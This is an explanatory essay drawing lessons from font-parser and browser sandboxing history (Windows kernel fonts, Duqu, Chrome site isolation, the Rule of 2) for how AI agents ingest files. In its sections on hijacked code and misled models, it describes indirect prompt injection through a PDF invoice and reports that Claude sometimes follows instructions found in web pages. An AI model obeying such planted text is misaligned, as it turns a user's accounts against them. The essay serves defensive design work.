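# Lessons from rendering-engine security for the perception layers of AI agents

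## Parsers, privileges and how an AI agent takes in what it reads

A rendering engine is the part of a browser or operating system that turns files and web pages into what appears on the screen. It has to interpret fonts, images, video and page markup made by strangers, and for two decades attackers have used errors in that code to take over computers. Browser and phone makers responded mostly with design changes. They moved the risky code into restricted processes, converted complicated files into simple ones before trusted code processed them, and rewrote decoders in programming languages that rule out the most common errors.

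AI agents now take in the same files. An agent is a system built around an AI model that pursues a goal for its user by taking actions, such as clicking a button or sending an email. Its perception layer is everything between the outside world and its decisions, including the code that fetches a file, decodes it, and resizes the pictures or extracts the text, and the model that reads the result. Most of this layer is ordinary software with ordinary weaknesses, but words in the file can also mislead the model, even when all the code before it works correctly.

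### Why parsing goes wrong

A program receives a file as a row of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A parser, or decoder, is the code that turns those bytes into a structure the program can use, such as a grid of coloured dots for a photograph or a tree of headings and links for a web page. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers on the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, treats parsing as one of the riskiest jobs in the browser. Parsing is risky because the code takes different paths depending on the bytes, and each branch gives an attacker who chose those bytes another chance to steer it. A function that does the same arithmetic on any input is much easier to get right.

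Fonts are demanding to parse. Apple's *Font Tables* describes a font file as a collection of tables with a directory at the front. For each table, according to Microsoft's specification, the directory gives an offset (how far into the file the table starts) and a length. The parser has to jump to wherever those numbers point, and whoever made the file chose them. An offset can point past the end of the file, and a length can run into the next table. Some tables contain programs that help fit the letter shapes to the screen's pixels. Microsoft's *fpgm* (2002) describes one table of instructions that run once, when the font is first used. A computer that displays a font from an unknown source may therefore also be running a very limited program from that source.

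A wrong number in a file can make a parser overwrite memory. Suppose a format stores a list of items and puts the number of items at the front, and someone makes a file that gives the number as 10 but contains 20 items. The parser reads the 10 and reserves a block of memory, called a buffer, for 10 items. It then copies items until the list runs out. The first ten fill the buffer, and the other ten overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. The parser can prevent this by checking that the data will fit before copying it. A large program needs thousands of such checks, and missing just one is enough to allow this kind of damage.

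Often the overflow only crashes the program. But a program also keeps in memory the addresses of instructions it will run later. If the surplus items overwrite one of those addresses, the processor jumps to wherever the new value points. An attacker who chose the items may be able to make it run their own code and so take control of the process.

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. C and C++ leave the necessary checks to the programmer, while memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most of these bugs by design. The Chromium project cites a finding by Matt Miller of Microsoft that memory-safety bugs make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities that security updates fix each year. In Chromium's own records, as of March 2019, all but about 5 of 130 public bugs at the highest severity obviously came from memory corruption.

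### Limiting what a hijacked program can do

The damage a hijacked parser can do depends on which process it runs in. An operating system runs programs as processes and gives each process its own memory, which unrelated processes cannot access. Each process also has privileges, which determine what the system allows it to do, such as reading files, using the network or controlling the whole machine. The core of the operating system has among the highest privileges. Processes that run under a person's account have fewer, but can do anything that person can do. Processes in a sandbox have among the lowest privileges, because a sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what code can do even after an attacker controls it.

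Sandboxes apply a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they argued that designers should aim for fewer and less serious ones. Least privilege mainly makes flaws less serious. Designers who can build internal walls ("firewalls", in the paper) can also use it to decide where to put them.

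*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how to split one program, the OpenSSH server, into parts with different privileges. OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server used to hold superuser privileges, which amount to control of the whole machine, throughout every connection. It needed them only occasionally, for instance to look up a password or sign a message with the machine's secret key, but an exploitable bug anywhere in the server could give an attacker control of the machine.

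Provos and colleagues split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic. A privileged monitor waits behind it and performs the few operations that need special powers. The two communicate by messages, small structured requests and replies that pass from one process to the other. The monitor checks each request against a short list of what it permits at that stage of the login, and if a request is not on the list, the monitor shuts down. The requests are narrow on purpose. The child can ask for a signature, for example, but no request exists that would give it the key. This is privilege separation: the part of a program that handles untrusted input holds few privileges, and the part that holds many never handles that input directly. (Saltzer and Schroeder's similar-sounding "separation of privilege" means something else, a lock that takes two keys.)

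The split changed only about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 more. It barely slowed logins, which took 0.777 seconds on average instead of 0.775. Counting the libraries OpenSSH relied on, about two thirds of the code now ran without privileges. From this, Provos and colleagues made what they called a back-of-the-envelope estimate that two thirds of future bugs would do no serious harm. The estimate assumes that bugs are spread evenly through code.

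The record of actual bugs is better evidence. The split would have contained one in zlib, a compression library from another project, which no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Another, unknown when the split was designed, would otherwise have let a stranger take over the machine without logging in. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory. An attacker who hijacks the child can still open connections on the local network, use up the machine's resources, or send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug there. Keeping the monitor small and its messages simple reduces the risk from malformed requests.

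It is harder to keep messages simple when they must carry something complicated, such as an image. PNG, a common image format, is complex enough that its C decoder has had memory-corruption bugs. Chromium's solution is to decode the PNG in a process with few privileges and pass on only the pixels, their dimensions and a little information on how to interpret them. This simple, fixed format is a canonical intermediate form. If a malicious PNG takes over the decoder, the attacker can still send bad data to the privileged side, but the code there has so little to parse that it should be able to reject the data safely. Bugs may remain in the code that unpacks the messages, but under the guideline this risk is acceptable because that code is small and easy to test.

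The conversion protects the program that receives the data, but the data can still be false or malicious. Chromium's example is a file path that the code can parse without any memory error, yet the path may still point to a folder it shouldn't reach.

### From a web page or a PDF to a decision

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes perception as the first stage of an agent, where the system turns input into a form the model can take. This stage is easiest to see in the manuals AI companies write for developers. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, for example, explains how to connect a browser to Claude, the company's AI model.

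Suppose a user asks the agent to find the installation instructions on a software company's website. The model outputs a request to open the address, and the developer's application opens it in a real browser. The browser fetches the page, parses the markup, decodes the fonts and images, runs the scripts and lays everything out. All of this is rendering-engine work that carries the risks of parsing, and it happens before the model receives any of the page.

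The application then sends the model the page's visible text, its accessibility tree, a screenshot, or some combination of these. The accessibility tree is an outline of the page's links, buttons and text boxes that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. Each element in the outline has a short label, so the model can request a click on a particular link by giving its label. The application clicks the link, the next page loads, and the process repeats until the model has the information the task requires.

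Before the model can read any of this, the system has to divide it into tokens. In text, each token stands for a short string of characters. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the guide to a lighter method that retrieves text without running a page's scripts, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. For images, Anthropic's *Vision* gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each whole or partial patch as one token. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels makes a grid of 69 by 39, or 2,691 patches.

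Models before Claude 4.7 accept at most 1,568 patches, so that screenshot has to shrink to 1456 by 819 pixels first. Anthropic's service shrinks ordinary images itself, but it rejects browser screenshots that are too large, so the developer's application must resize them. Shrinking can remove a lot of detail, so what the model reads can differ a good deal from what was in the file. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 by 6000 pixel image that goes from 35,344 patches to 2,500.

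According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system converts each page of a PDF into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same procedure for OpenAI's models. Drawing the page means decoding the PDF's fonts and pictures, while extracting the text means going through the file's structure for a different purpose. On Amazon's cloud service, a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text alone and about 7,000 as text and images together. The model uses both versions to answer the user or, in an agent, to pick the next action.

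A flaw in a decoder would expose the computer that runs it. In the browser setup, decoding happens on the developer's machines because, as Anthropic notes, nothing runs on its side. When a developer sends a PDF straight to the model, decoding happens on the provider's side.

### Hijacked code and misled models

When an agent that handles its user's email receives an invoice as a PDF, the invoice can do harm in two different ways.

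A malicious invoice might exploit a memory-safety bug in the code that renders the page. The attacker then controls the rendering process and can do whatever that process has permission to do. The attack doesn't depend on what the invoice says or on the model, which may never receive the page. Browsers and phones have long had this problem, and the remedies developed for them apply here too.

The PDF might instead be well formed. The decoders process it without error, but the extracted text includes a passage meant for the model, which the model treats as a request from its user. The attacker doesn't control any process, but can influence the agent's choices and, through them, use the user's email account. This is prompt injection: material a model reads contains text or images that the model wrongly treats as instructions.

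Researchers who studied prompt injection at first mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that once applications feed a model web pages and emails, an attacker can affect someone else's session by leaving text where the model is likely to retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that for a model with retrieval, processing untrusted data is analogous to running arbitrary code.

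The analogy holds up to a point. In a buffer overflow, too, input that should have been only data ends up deciding what the machine does. But that program had a boundary between data and instructions, which a bug broke and a fix can restore. A language model has little such boundary to restore. Díaz and colleagues write that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of their input, so the user's instructions and a stranger's web page arrive in the same stream.

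Training helps AI agents resist injected instructions but does not make them immune. Anthropic says in its guide, which covers its 2026 models, that it has trained Claude to resist such instructions and that separate classifiers scan what the browser returns. The guide also warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds in a page, even when they conflict with the user's.

A defence against parser exploits may not stop prompt injection, and vice versa. A sandbox around the PDF decoder contains an attacker who hijacks the decoder, but the decoder still passes on the text of the invoice, including any injected instructions, because that is its job. Rewriting the decoder in Rust doesn't change the text, and reducing the page to pixels doesn't help either, since a model can read words in a picture. Conversely, a model that never fell for an injected instruction would not protect against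 a bug in the font code.

Least privilege is the one idea that plainly applies to both the decoder and the model. It means limiting the decoder's process and limiting what the agent can do with the model's output. Anthropic accordingly advises developers to use a dedicated low-privilege account when a task needs a login, and to have a person confirm any change to an account. Some researchers go further and split the model, much as Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH, so that one model reads untrusted pages and another chooses the actions.

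The hard part is drawing up the list of permitted requests. A login has only a handful of steps, so OpenSSH's monitor could have a complete list in advance. But an agent's user may ask for almost anything, and Díaz and colleagues caution that fixed restrictions can make a versatile agent much less useful. They suggest changing the permissions with the task so that, for example, an agent helping with a short story could not delete files.

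## Fonts in the Windows kernel

Windows parsed fonts in its kernel, the core of the operating system, for almost twenty years. Code that runs there can change any memory on the machine, and the kernel enforces the limits on every other program, so no sandbox confines an attacker who takes over a font parser inside it. Microsoft put the font parser there for speed, before documents and web pages commonly included their own fonts.

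### Speed and the move into the kernel

Early versions of Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows, drew text and pictures in a separate process called CSRSS. To draw on the screen, a program sent that process a request and waited. In Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, Microsoft moved the drawing code, called the Graphics Device Interface (GDI), into the kernel. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* reports that on a Pentium 100 processor, switching to the separate process took 60 to 70 microseconds, while switching into the kernel took 4 or 5. A program could make hundreds of graphics calls a second. The paper also reports that the change made PowerPoint display slides 15 to 20 percent faster and saved between 256 kilobytes and a megabyte of memory.

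Microsoft told its customers that moving the graphics code from CSRSS into the kernel would make no difference to security. It argued that a faulty program still could not write to the kernel's memory, and that a crash inside the kernel would leave the user no worse off because Windows already shut down whenever CSRSS crashed. Microsoft conceded that a flaw in the graphics code could now damage other parts of the kernel, but relied on its testing to keep such flaws out. This reasoning covered accidents but not files built to trigger a flaw on purpose. Keeping the code in CSRSS might not have stopped an attacker either, since CSRSS had special privileges of its own. But an operating system can remove privileges from a separate process, which it cannot do for code inside the kernel.

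Windows NT 4.0 also brought a second font engine into the kernel. Adobe introduced the Type 1 font format in the 1980s, and on other versions of Windows its Type Manager program had to patch itself into the system to display these fonts. In NT 4.0 the Type Manager became a kernel driver, according to *Reverse engineering and exploiting font rasterizers* (Mateusz Jurczyk, 2015). Jurczyk worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. From then on, Microsoft's kernel code parsed TrueType fonts, while Adobe's driver parsed Type 1 fonts and, later, the OpenType fonts that describe letters in Adobe's way.

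Documents and web pages then began to embed fonts so that they would display correctly on computers that lacked the typeface. Any program that drew such a font through GDI passed an untrusted file to the kernel. A flaw in a font parser normally gives an attacker control of the program that opened the file, but with GDI it could also give control of the kernel (Microsoft, 2017).

### Duqu and the copied code

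In October 2011 a laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics alerted the security company Symantec to spyware it had named Duqu. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere found it almost identical to Stuxnet, the worm built to sabotage uranium enrichment in Iran. Duqu instead gathered information, such as design documents, from makers of industrial systems and from other companies, apparently to prepare a later attack. The researchers believed it had reached six to ten organisations, and they confirmed infections in eight countries.

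In two cases, the attackers emailed a chosen target a Word document that exploited a flaw in the parsing of TrueType fonts. The victim opened the document in Word, but the kernel parsed the font, and from there the attackers could install Duqu.

Microsoft (2011) fixed the flaw that December in security bulletin MS11-087. The kernel code did not check properly before writing to a buffer, so it could write more data than the buffer could hold. A web page with an embedded font could also have triggered the flaw. The bulletin rated it critical on every supported release of Windows, because an attacker could install programs, delete data or create accounts with full administrative rights. Until users installed the fix, they could protect themselves by blocking a Windows library for embedded fonts, but programs that relied on such fonts would then display them incorrectly.

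Five months later Microsoft had to fix the same flaw again, because several of its products contained copies of the kernel's flawed font code. Microsoft (2012) lists copies in the Windows graphics library GDI+, Office's own version of that library, the Silverlight browser plug-in and the viewer for Windows Journal. The copy in GDI+ was the most troublesome because browsers from other companies might use it to draw fonts from web pages. Microsoft's engineers found several of the copies with a new tool, built with the company's research division, that searches Microsoft's products for duplicates of flawed code.

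### Jurczyk's audit and a year of fuzzing

Adobe's font code had spread in a similar way. In a 2015 study, Jurczyk found descendants of one codebase in the Windows kernel driver, in two newer Microsoft components for displaying text (DirectWrite and WPF), and in Adobe Reader. Different groups maintained these versions, so a fix in one did not necessarily reach the others.

Jurczyk audited the part of the kernel driver that runs the small programs that draw the letters in these fonts. He found eight vulnerabilities in the kernel. Five of them were also in Adobe Reader, one was also in DirectWrite and WPF, and three were only in the kernel. The most privileged copy of the code therefore had the most flaws, at least among those the audit looked for.

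Part of the trouble was that the driver still supported every instruction that had ever belonged to either font format. One of the eight flaws was in an instruction for Multiple Master fonts, a 1991 Adobe extension that lets a single font vary smoothly between styles, such as light and bold. Only 38 such fonts were ever released. The instruction was in the OpenType specification from 1998 to 2000, but the code for it was still in the kernel fifteen years after its removal.

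An attacker could use that flaw twice, as Jurczyk (2015) described in a series of articles. In Adobe Reader, it allowed a malicious font to run code inside Reader's sandbox. In the kernel of 32-bit Windows 8.1, it then allowed the attacker to escape the sandbox. Reader's sandbox relied on the kernel to enforce its limits, and the kernel used the same faulty code to parse fonts for sandboxed programs.

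The rest of the kernel's font code was too large to audit by hand, so in May 2015 Project Zero turned to fuzzing, which means feeding a program many slightly damaged files to see which ones crash it. The team started with nearly 20,000 fonts selected from a larger collection gathered on the web. Software altered the fonts at random, displayed each one on an emulated Windows computer and recorded any crashes. In three rounds of testing over about a year, the team found 16 vulnerabilities, 11 of them in the first round. The tests ran on Windows 7, but Jurczyk reports that nearly all the bugs were still present in newer versions.

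Other people already knew about two of the bugs. In July 2015 someone leaked the internal files of Hacking Team, a seller of surveillance software, and researchers found in them a working exploit for an OpenType flaw that Jurczyk had reported in May. Microsoft issued an emergency fix. A month later it emerged that a group called Keen Team had used a TrueType flaw from the same batch in March at Pwn2Own, a contest for breaking into current software. The flaw had let them escape a sandbox and take over the whole system.

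These two had been the easiest of all to find. Trivial changes to many ordinary fonts triggered them, and Jurczyk's software hit them constantly. Jurczyk saw this as the case for fuzzing, because if researchers clear out the easy bugs, attackers have to work harder to find the remaining ones, and some will give up. By mid-2016 the team's methods no longer found anything new in the kernel.

However, the tests missed failures outside the kernel. In November 2016 the test program crashed while Windows kept running, which should not have happened if all font parsing took place in the kernel. Jurczyk traced the crash to Uniscribe, a text-display library whose code dates to Windows 2000. The tests had been running Uniscribe's code all along, but the system detected only crashes of the whole machine. Once it also detected crashes of the test program, it found problems within days. In March 2017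 Microsoft fixed 29 bugs in Uniscribe. Eight corrupted memory and might have allowed an attacker to run code, and the other 21 made Uniscribe read memory it should not have.

Uniscribe runs inside whichever program draws the text, so a hijacked copy has that program's privileges. AI agents that both draw a PDF's pages and extract its text may similarly use a different font or PDF library for each step. A team that isolates or patches only the library it knows about leaves the other exposed.

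### The move back out

Windows 10, released in July 2015, moved GDI's font parsing out of the kernel and into a separate process, fontdrvhost.exe. This process runs in an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox in which a process can open a file or other resource only if that resource explicitly allows it. Each login session has its own font process, which runs under a special account with minimal privileges and has none of the optional permissions, called capabilities, that an AppContainer can receive.

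Microsoft did not publicly discuss the change for a year. *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, the slides for a talk by Microsoft engineers at the Black Hat security conference in 2016, listed it among the defences that Pwn2Own and data on attacks had influenced. The European Union's security response team, CERT-EU, later associated the lower risk with a Windows 10 version from 2017, but the earlier date fits the record better. In March 2016, Microsoft was already telling users that an OpenType flaw let an attacker run code on older systems, but on Windows 10 only inside an AppContainer.

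A second defence limits which programs can reach the kernel's graphics code. Programs use the kernel's services through system calls. Since Windows 8, a program can disable its own access to the calls that lead to the graphics code, and an attacker who later takes over the program cannot restore that access. Chrome does this for the processes that render web pages. In August 2016, Microsoft gave its Edge browser a filter on the same calls.

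Isolating the font process also allowed Microsoft to withdraw its unpopular advice that organisations block GDI from loading any font outside the system's font folder, to which only administrators can add files. The block was effective but broke web pages, because many sites store their logos and icons as fonts. In Internet Explorer it removed the logos from Microsoft's MSN home page, and it affected buttons such as "delete" in the web version of Office. In 2017 Microsoft judged that, with the parser in a sandbox, the block's benefits no longer justified the disruption. Designers of AI agents face a similar choice when they decide whether an agent may open a complicated file format. Refusing the format is safest, but isolating the decoder well may reduce the risk enough that users can keep the feature.

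### The Type 1 flaws of 2020

In early 2020, Google's researchers discovered attackers using two previously unknown flaws in Windows' Type 1 font code, CVE-2020-0938 and CVE-2020-1020. The attackers first took over the Chrome process that renders web pages. Jurczyk and Glazunov found that the font flaws then let the attackers escape that process's sandbox on older versions of Windows.

Both flaws were in code for Multiple Master fonts, which had already caused security problems in 2015, and both arose because the code did not check that the font's data would fit into the space reserved for it. Jurczyk (2021) noted that Adobe had fixed both bugs in its own copy of the code several years earlier. Researchers had tested other parts of the driver heavily between 2015 and 2017 but had overlooked this one. Google reported the flaws on March 17, 2020, and Microsoft released fixes on April 14 that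 mainly added the missing checks.

Windows 10 ran the same faulty code in fontdrvhost.exe instead of the kernel. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, said of CVE-2020-1020 that opening or even previewing a malicious document on a vulnerable older system could give an attacker kernel privileges. On Windows 10, it said, the attacker's code would run with limited privileges in an AppContainer.

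On Windows 10, the attackers escaped the sandbox through a flaw in CSRSS instead of the font flaws. CSRSS is the process that drew Windows' graphics before NT 4.0. It still runs with high privileges, and so many Windows functions depend on it that even Chrome's sandbox cannot block access to it without making programs unstable. The flaw was in code that parses application manifests, files in which a program lists the components it needs, so the attackers were still exploiting a parser with high privileges.

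Jurczyk (2021), in *CVE-2020-1020*, judges that the new font process and the limits on graphics calls had together made font flaws of this kind useless for escaping a sandbox. On this account, the location of the code was not the only relevant change.

The exploit's lack of Windows 10 support may reflect the new font process or Chrome's own limits, and the two explanations are hard to separate. On Windows 10, Chrome blocked its page-rendering processes from making the graphics calls, so the attackers might have been unable to reach the font code from those processes, wherever that code ran. Yet Chrome did the same on Windows 8 and 8.1, and the exploit explicitly supported both. Jurczyk and Glazunov could not say why. Perhaps the attackers also used the exploit against other programs, or wrote it before Chrome adopted the limits by default. If it was that old, it may also predate Windows 10,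 and the lack of Windows 10 support would be weaker evidence about the new font process.

On Windows 8.1, the exploit relied on some of the kernel's memory structures being at a fixed location, which Microsoft had begun to randomise in Windows 10 in 2016. The attackers might therefore have had to rework the exploit for Windows 10 even if the font driver had stayed in the kernel. They also had a working escape through CSRSS, so they may not have needed another.

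In an earlier case, Microsoft tested a font exploit from 2016 on an up-to-date copy of Windows 10, and it failed. gHacks' *Microsoft* (2017), a news report on the tests, credits both the AppContainer and additional checks on font files, so this case also does not show what the AppContainer would have achieved alone.

The attackers' choice is therefore only moderate evidence for the redesign. The difference in privileges is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on what these attackers wanted or when they wrote their code. An attacker who hijacks a font driver in the kernel controls the machine, while one who hijacks fontdrvhost.exe needs another vulnerability to escape the AppContainer, according to CERT-EU. Someone who already controls a sandboxed Chrome process would gain little by breaking into another sandbox.

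### Flaws in the new font process

Moving the parser did not fix any of its bugs. The two Type 1 flaws remained in Windows 10 for almost five years after the move, and researchers kept finding others. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Windows fontdrvhost Font Parsing Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020) describes one in fontdrvhost.exe. Visiting a malicious page or opening a malicious file could make the process write past the end of a buffer, much as the kernel had done with Duqu's font nine years earlier. Removing such errors takes other work, such as more testing or rewriting the font code in Rust.

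The flaw let an attacker run code with the minimal privileges of the font process. On the same day, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, published another font flaw that let an attacker who already had access to the machine run code in the kernel. That outcome would be expected on Windows 8.1 and earlier, where the kernel still parsed these fonts.

Jurczyk called running code in the font process "still a viable option", though much more limited than taking over the kernel. Because one process serves a whole login session, a font from one document might let an attacker interfere with the text that other programs display. An attacker could also start from the font process and look for a second flaw in Windows.

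If an AI agent decodes fonts in the same process that stores its user's email password, an attacker who exploits a font bug could take the password even if the kernel never handles fonts.

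## How Chrome handles web pages, images and fonts

Until 2008 most web browsers ran as a single process, usually with all the user's privileges. A memory-safety bug in the image decoder could expose the user's files. Chrome, which Google released that year, sandboxed the code that interprets web pages. Chrome's developers have since given each website its own process, adopted a rule for new code that handles untrusted input, and begun to replace C and C++ decoders with Rust versions.

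### The browser process and the renderer

In 2008 Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, described a browser in two parts. A renderer is a sandboxed process that parses a page's markup, decodes its images, runs its scripts and turns the result into a picture. The browser process runs outside the sandbox with the user's privileges. It draws the windows, fetches data from the network, saves files, and stores passwords and cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in to a website. (Barth and colleagues called this part the "browser kernel", but it is separate from the operating system's kernel.)

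A renderer that needs something from outside its sandbox has to request it from the browser process. When a user attaches a file to an email, for example, the browser process displays the list of files, and choosing a file gives the renderer permission to upload it. The renderer cannot pick a file itself. Renderers can request any web address, but most cannot request an address that points to the user's disk.

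The browser process also avoids decoding images. To show a website's icon next to the page title, it downloads the image and sends it undecoded to a renderer. The renderer returns an uncompressed grid of pixels, which the browser process copies to the screen. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the image decoder can therefore use it to take over the renderer but not the browser process.

Chrome's design made some exceptions for speed and compatibility. The browser process parsed the headers of network responses and decompressed their contents, because moving that work would have complicated and slowed the network code. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because existing plug-ins were built to use the webcam or write to the disk. An attacker could therefore still install malware through a flaw in a plug-in.

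Barth and colleagues estimated how much the split would help by taking the 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and working out where each would have been in Chromium. They placed 87 in the renderer. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, they placed 38 (about 70%) in the renderer and 11 in the browser process, and could not place the other 5. Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped much with the 11, because eight of them came from passing unchecked values to operating system functions that the browser would still have to call.

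That is close to the two thirds that Provos and colleagues estimated for OpenSSH, and it is more reliable because it is based on actual bugs instead of lines of code. It is still rough, because the bugs came from other browsers and companies count bugs differently. A single Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 bugs. The sandbox was also meant only to stop an attacker from installing malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files.

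A bug that the team found before Chrome's first public release illustrates the limit. The library that parsed XML, a markup format, let a malicious page include content from any address. The renderer passed these requests to the browser process without checking them. The browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk but allowed requests to other websites, so the page could read content that should have been off limits.

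Browsers normally prevent this with the same-origin policy, under which a script from one origin generally cannot read data from another. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address (such as "https", "example.com" and 443). In the 2008 design the renderer enforced the policy, so anyone who hijacked a renderer could get around it and obtain the cookies for every site and all the passwords saved in the browser. Barth and colleagues knew about this weakness but left it out of scope because research browsers with stricter separation broke existing websites.

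### A renderer for each site

This gap became more serious as people moved their email, documents and banking to the web. A hijacked renderer could not read the user's disk, but an attacker might no longer need the disk to get this data. Chrome already used roughly one renderer per tab, but a page can display another site's page inside a frame, as many do with adverts. Chrome ran both pages in the same renderer, so an attacker's page could load the user's email site in a frame, exploit a bug in the renderer and read the email.

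*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome's developers closed most of this gap by dedicating each renderer to one site. They began the work to defend against hijacked renderers, but the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks on processors, made it urgent. Processors save time by running some instructions before they know whether the program needs them. This leaves traces that a script can use to infer data elsewhere in its process's memory, even if the browser has no bugs.

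Browser makers first tried to make the attacks harder. They made the clocks available to scripts less precise, because the attacks depend on timing, and changed how browsers compile scripts. Attackers could get around the imprecise clocks, and the compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15% and didn't cover every variant. Site isolation instead keeps other sites' data out of a script's process, since the script may be able to read everything there. Once site isolation was in place on desktop computers, Chrome could restore the precise clocks and drop the compiler changes.

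The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to. If a renderer requests another site's cookies or passwords, the browser process refuses, and it can also shut the renderer down, because a properly working renderer would never make such a request. A frame from another site gets its own renderer, and a separate process combines the renderers' output into one page.

The browser process cannot block all data from other sites, because web pages routinely load images and scripts from them. It therefore blocks HTML, XML and JSON, which often carry private data and which pages do not normally load this way. Many websites label their files wrongly, so Chrome also checks whether the beginning of a file matches its label. With this check, it blocks under 1% of responses, compared with the 20% it would have blocked by relying on labels alone.

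A site is broader than an origin. The origin https://bar.foo.example.com:8000, for instance, belongs to the site https://example.com. Reis and colleagues chose the broader unit because up to 13.4% of page loads changed their origin while running, and separating origins would have broken those pages. As a result, one company's services can share a renderer. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who publishes a page on Google's free hosting service. A user who visits the page might expose their Google files or payments, because the page and those services are all under google.com.

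The bug record suggests that site isolation works within those limits. Between 2014 and 2018, Chrome received reports of 94 bugs that let one site read another's pages. Site isolation blocks most attacks of this kind, whichever bug they use. Chrome received 9 such reports in the six months before it deployed site isolation in mid-2018, and 2 in the six months after. These numbers are small, and researchers may have looked for other kinds of bug once these became less valuable. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 67 turned on site isolation for all sites on desktop, and Chrome 77 turned it on for Android, but only for sites that users log in to.

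Site isolation does not protect a page from the images, video and fonts it loads, because the renderer decodes them in the same process as the page, even when they come from another site. Narayan and colleagues found that over 93% of the 500 most popular websites loaded at least one such file from another origin. If a bank's page uses a font from a compromised server, an attacker could take control of the user's account.

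### The Rule of 2

Splitting a browser into processes does little good if programmers keep adding risky code to the privileged one. Chromium addresses this with its Rule of 2, which allows a piece of code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. The security team generally rejects changes that combine all three.

Input is untrustworthy if it comes from a source that the Chromium project cannot vouch for or if its format is at all complicated. C, C++ and assembly language count as unsafe. Code has high privilege if it runs under the user's own account, as the browser process does. C++ code that parsed a downloaded file in the browser process would break the rule, so its programmer would have to change the language, the process or the input.

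Using a memory-safe language suits Android, where starting a new process is especially resource-intensive. Chromium has a GIF decoder in Java for this reason, and on all platforms it generates QR codes with a Rust library. But code in a memory-safe language may still call code in an unsafe one. Chromium does not accept Android's Java class for decoding images, BitmapFactory, as safe because it only passes the file to C++ code. AI software in Python has the same weakness when it passes images or video to decoders written in C.

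Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe". Chromium accepts a library with unsafe sections only if they are as small as possible, the rest of the program can reach them only through safe functions, and comments explain what each one relies on. A reviewer should be able to confirm that a section is correct without studying the whole library.

If the code has to stay in C++, it can run with fewer privileges. A programmer can put it in the renderer of the site that sent the data, or start a separate sandboxed process for it. Chrome uses a separate sandboxed process to check downloaded ZIP archives for malware. That process opens the archive and sends back its findings in a message. Chromium also has a shared sandboxed service that decodes several common formats.

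The rule also allows privileged C++ code to parse a complicated file if Chromium can verify cryptographically that the file comes from a trusted company, such as Google. Chrome's own updates work this way. The file can travel over an untrusted connection if its hash, a short value computed from its contents, matches one received over a trusted connection. The exception doesn't cover ordinary web pages, because anyone can write them.

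Chromium makes a few exceptions for code that its developers have good reason to trust. One is RE2, a library that searches text for patterns. It accepts only a limited pattern language, and its developers have tested it against hostile input for years.

The project also admits that some existing code breaks the rule. According to the guideline, for example, the network process on Windows handles large amounts of untrusted data in C++ and does not run in a sandbox by default. This example may be out of date, because *Security for Agents*, Chromium's guide for AI agents that look for bugs in the browser, states that every process except the browser process has a sandbox, although the network process has a weaker one than renderers do. Chromium fixed another violation by moving JSON parsing in the browser process from C++ to Rust.

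### From a PNG to a grid of pixels

Programmers can also comply by converting the input into a canonical intermediate form before privileged code parses it, as in Chromium's PNG example.

When the browser process needs to display a PNG from a website, it passes the file to a sandboxed process without examining the contents. The decoder there reads the image's properties, decompresses the data and works out the colour of every pixel.

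The decoder writes the colours into a bitmap, a grid with one entry per pixel. The sandboxed process then sends the browser process a message with the grid's width and height, a short description of how to interpret the colours, and the pixels, but nothing else from the PNG.

The browser process can check this message easily, even if a hijacked decoder sent it. Chromium considers only one bitmap format safe for privileged code to receive, a 32-bit format with four bytes per pixel. A 16-by-16-pixel icon therefore needs 1,024 bytes. If the message contains fewer, the browser process can discard it instead of reading past the end of the data.

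The conversion works because the grid has a simpler grammar than PNG. A format's grammar is the set of rules for which byte sequences are valid and what they mean. PNG has many optional parts and its data is compressed, so a decoder has to make many decisions based on bytes that the attacker chose, while the grid requires only a few. Converting the PNG into another complicated image format would achieve much less, because the browser process would then need a second complicated decoder, and a hijacked process could send that decoder any file the attacker chose.

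A simple format has drawbacks. The grid has no room for captions or other information that a PNG may contain. It is also uncompressed, so a full-screen image of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 8 megabytes, however small the PNG was. The Chromium project advises programmers to choose a sufficiently simple format and accept its limitations. Where no suitable format exists, they can define a new type of message with fields only for the information they need.

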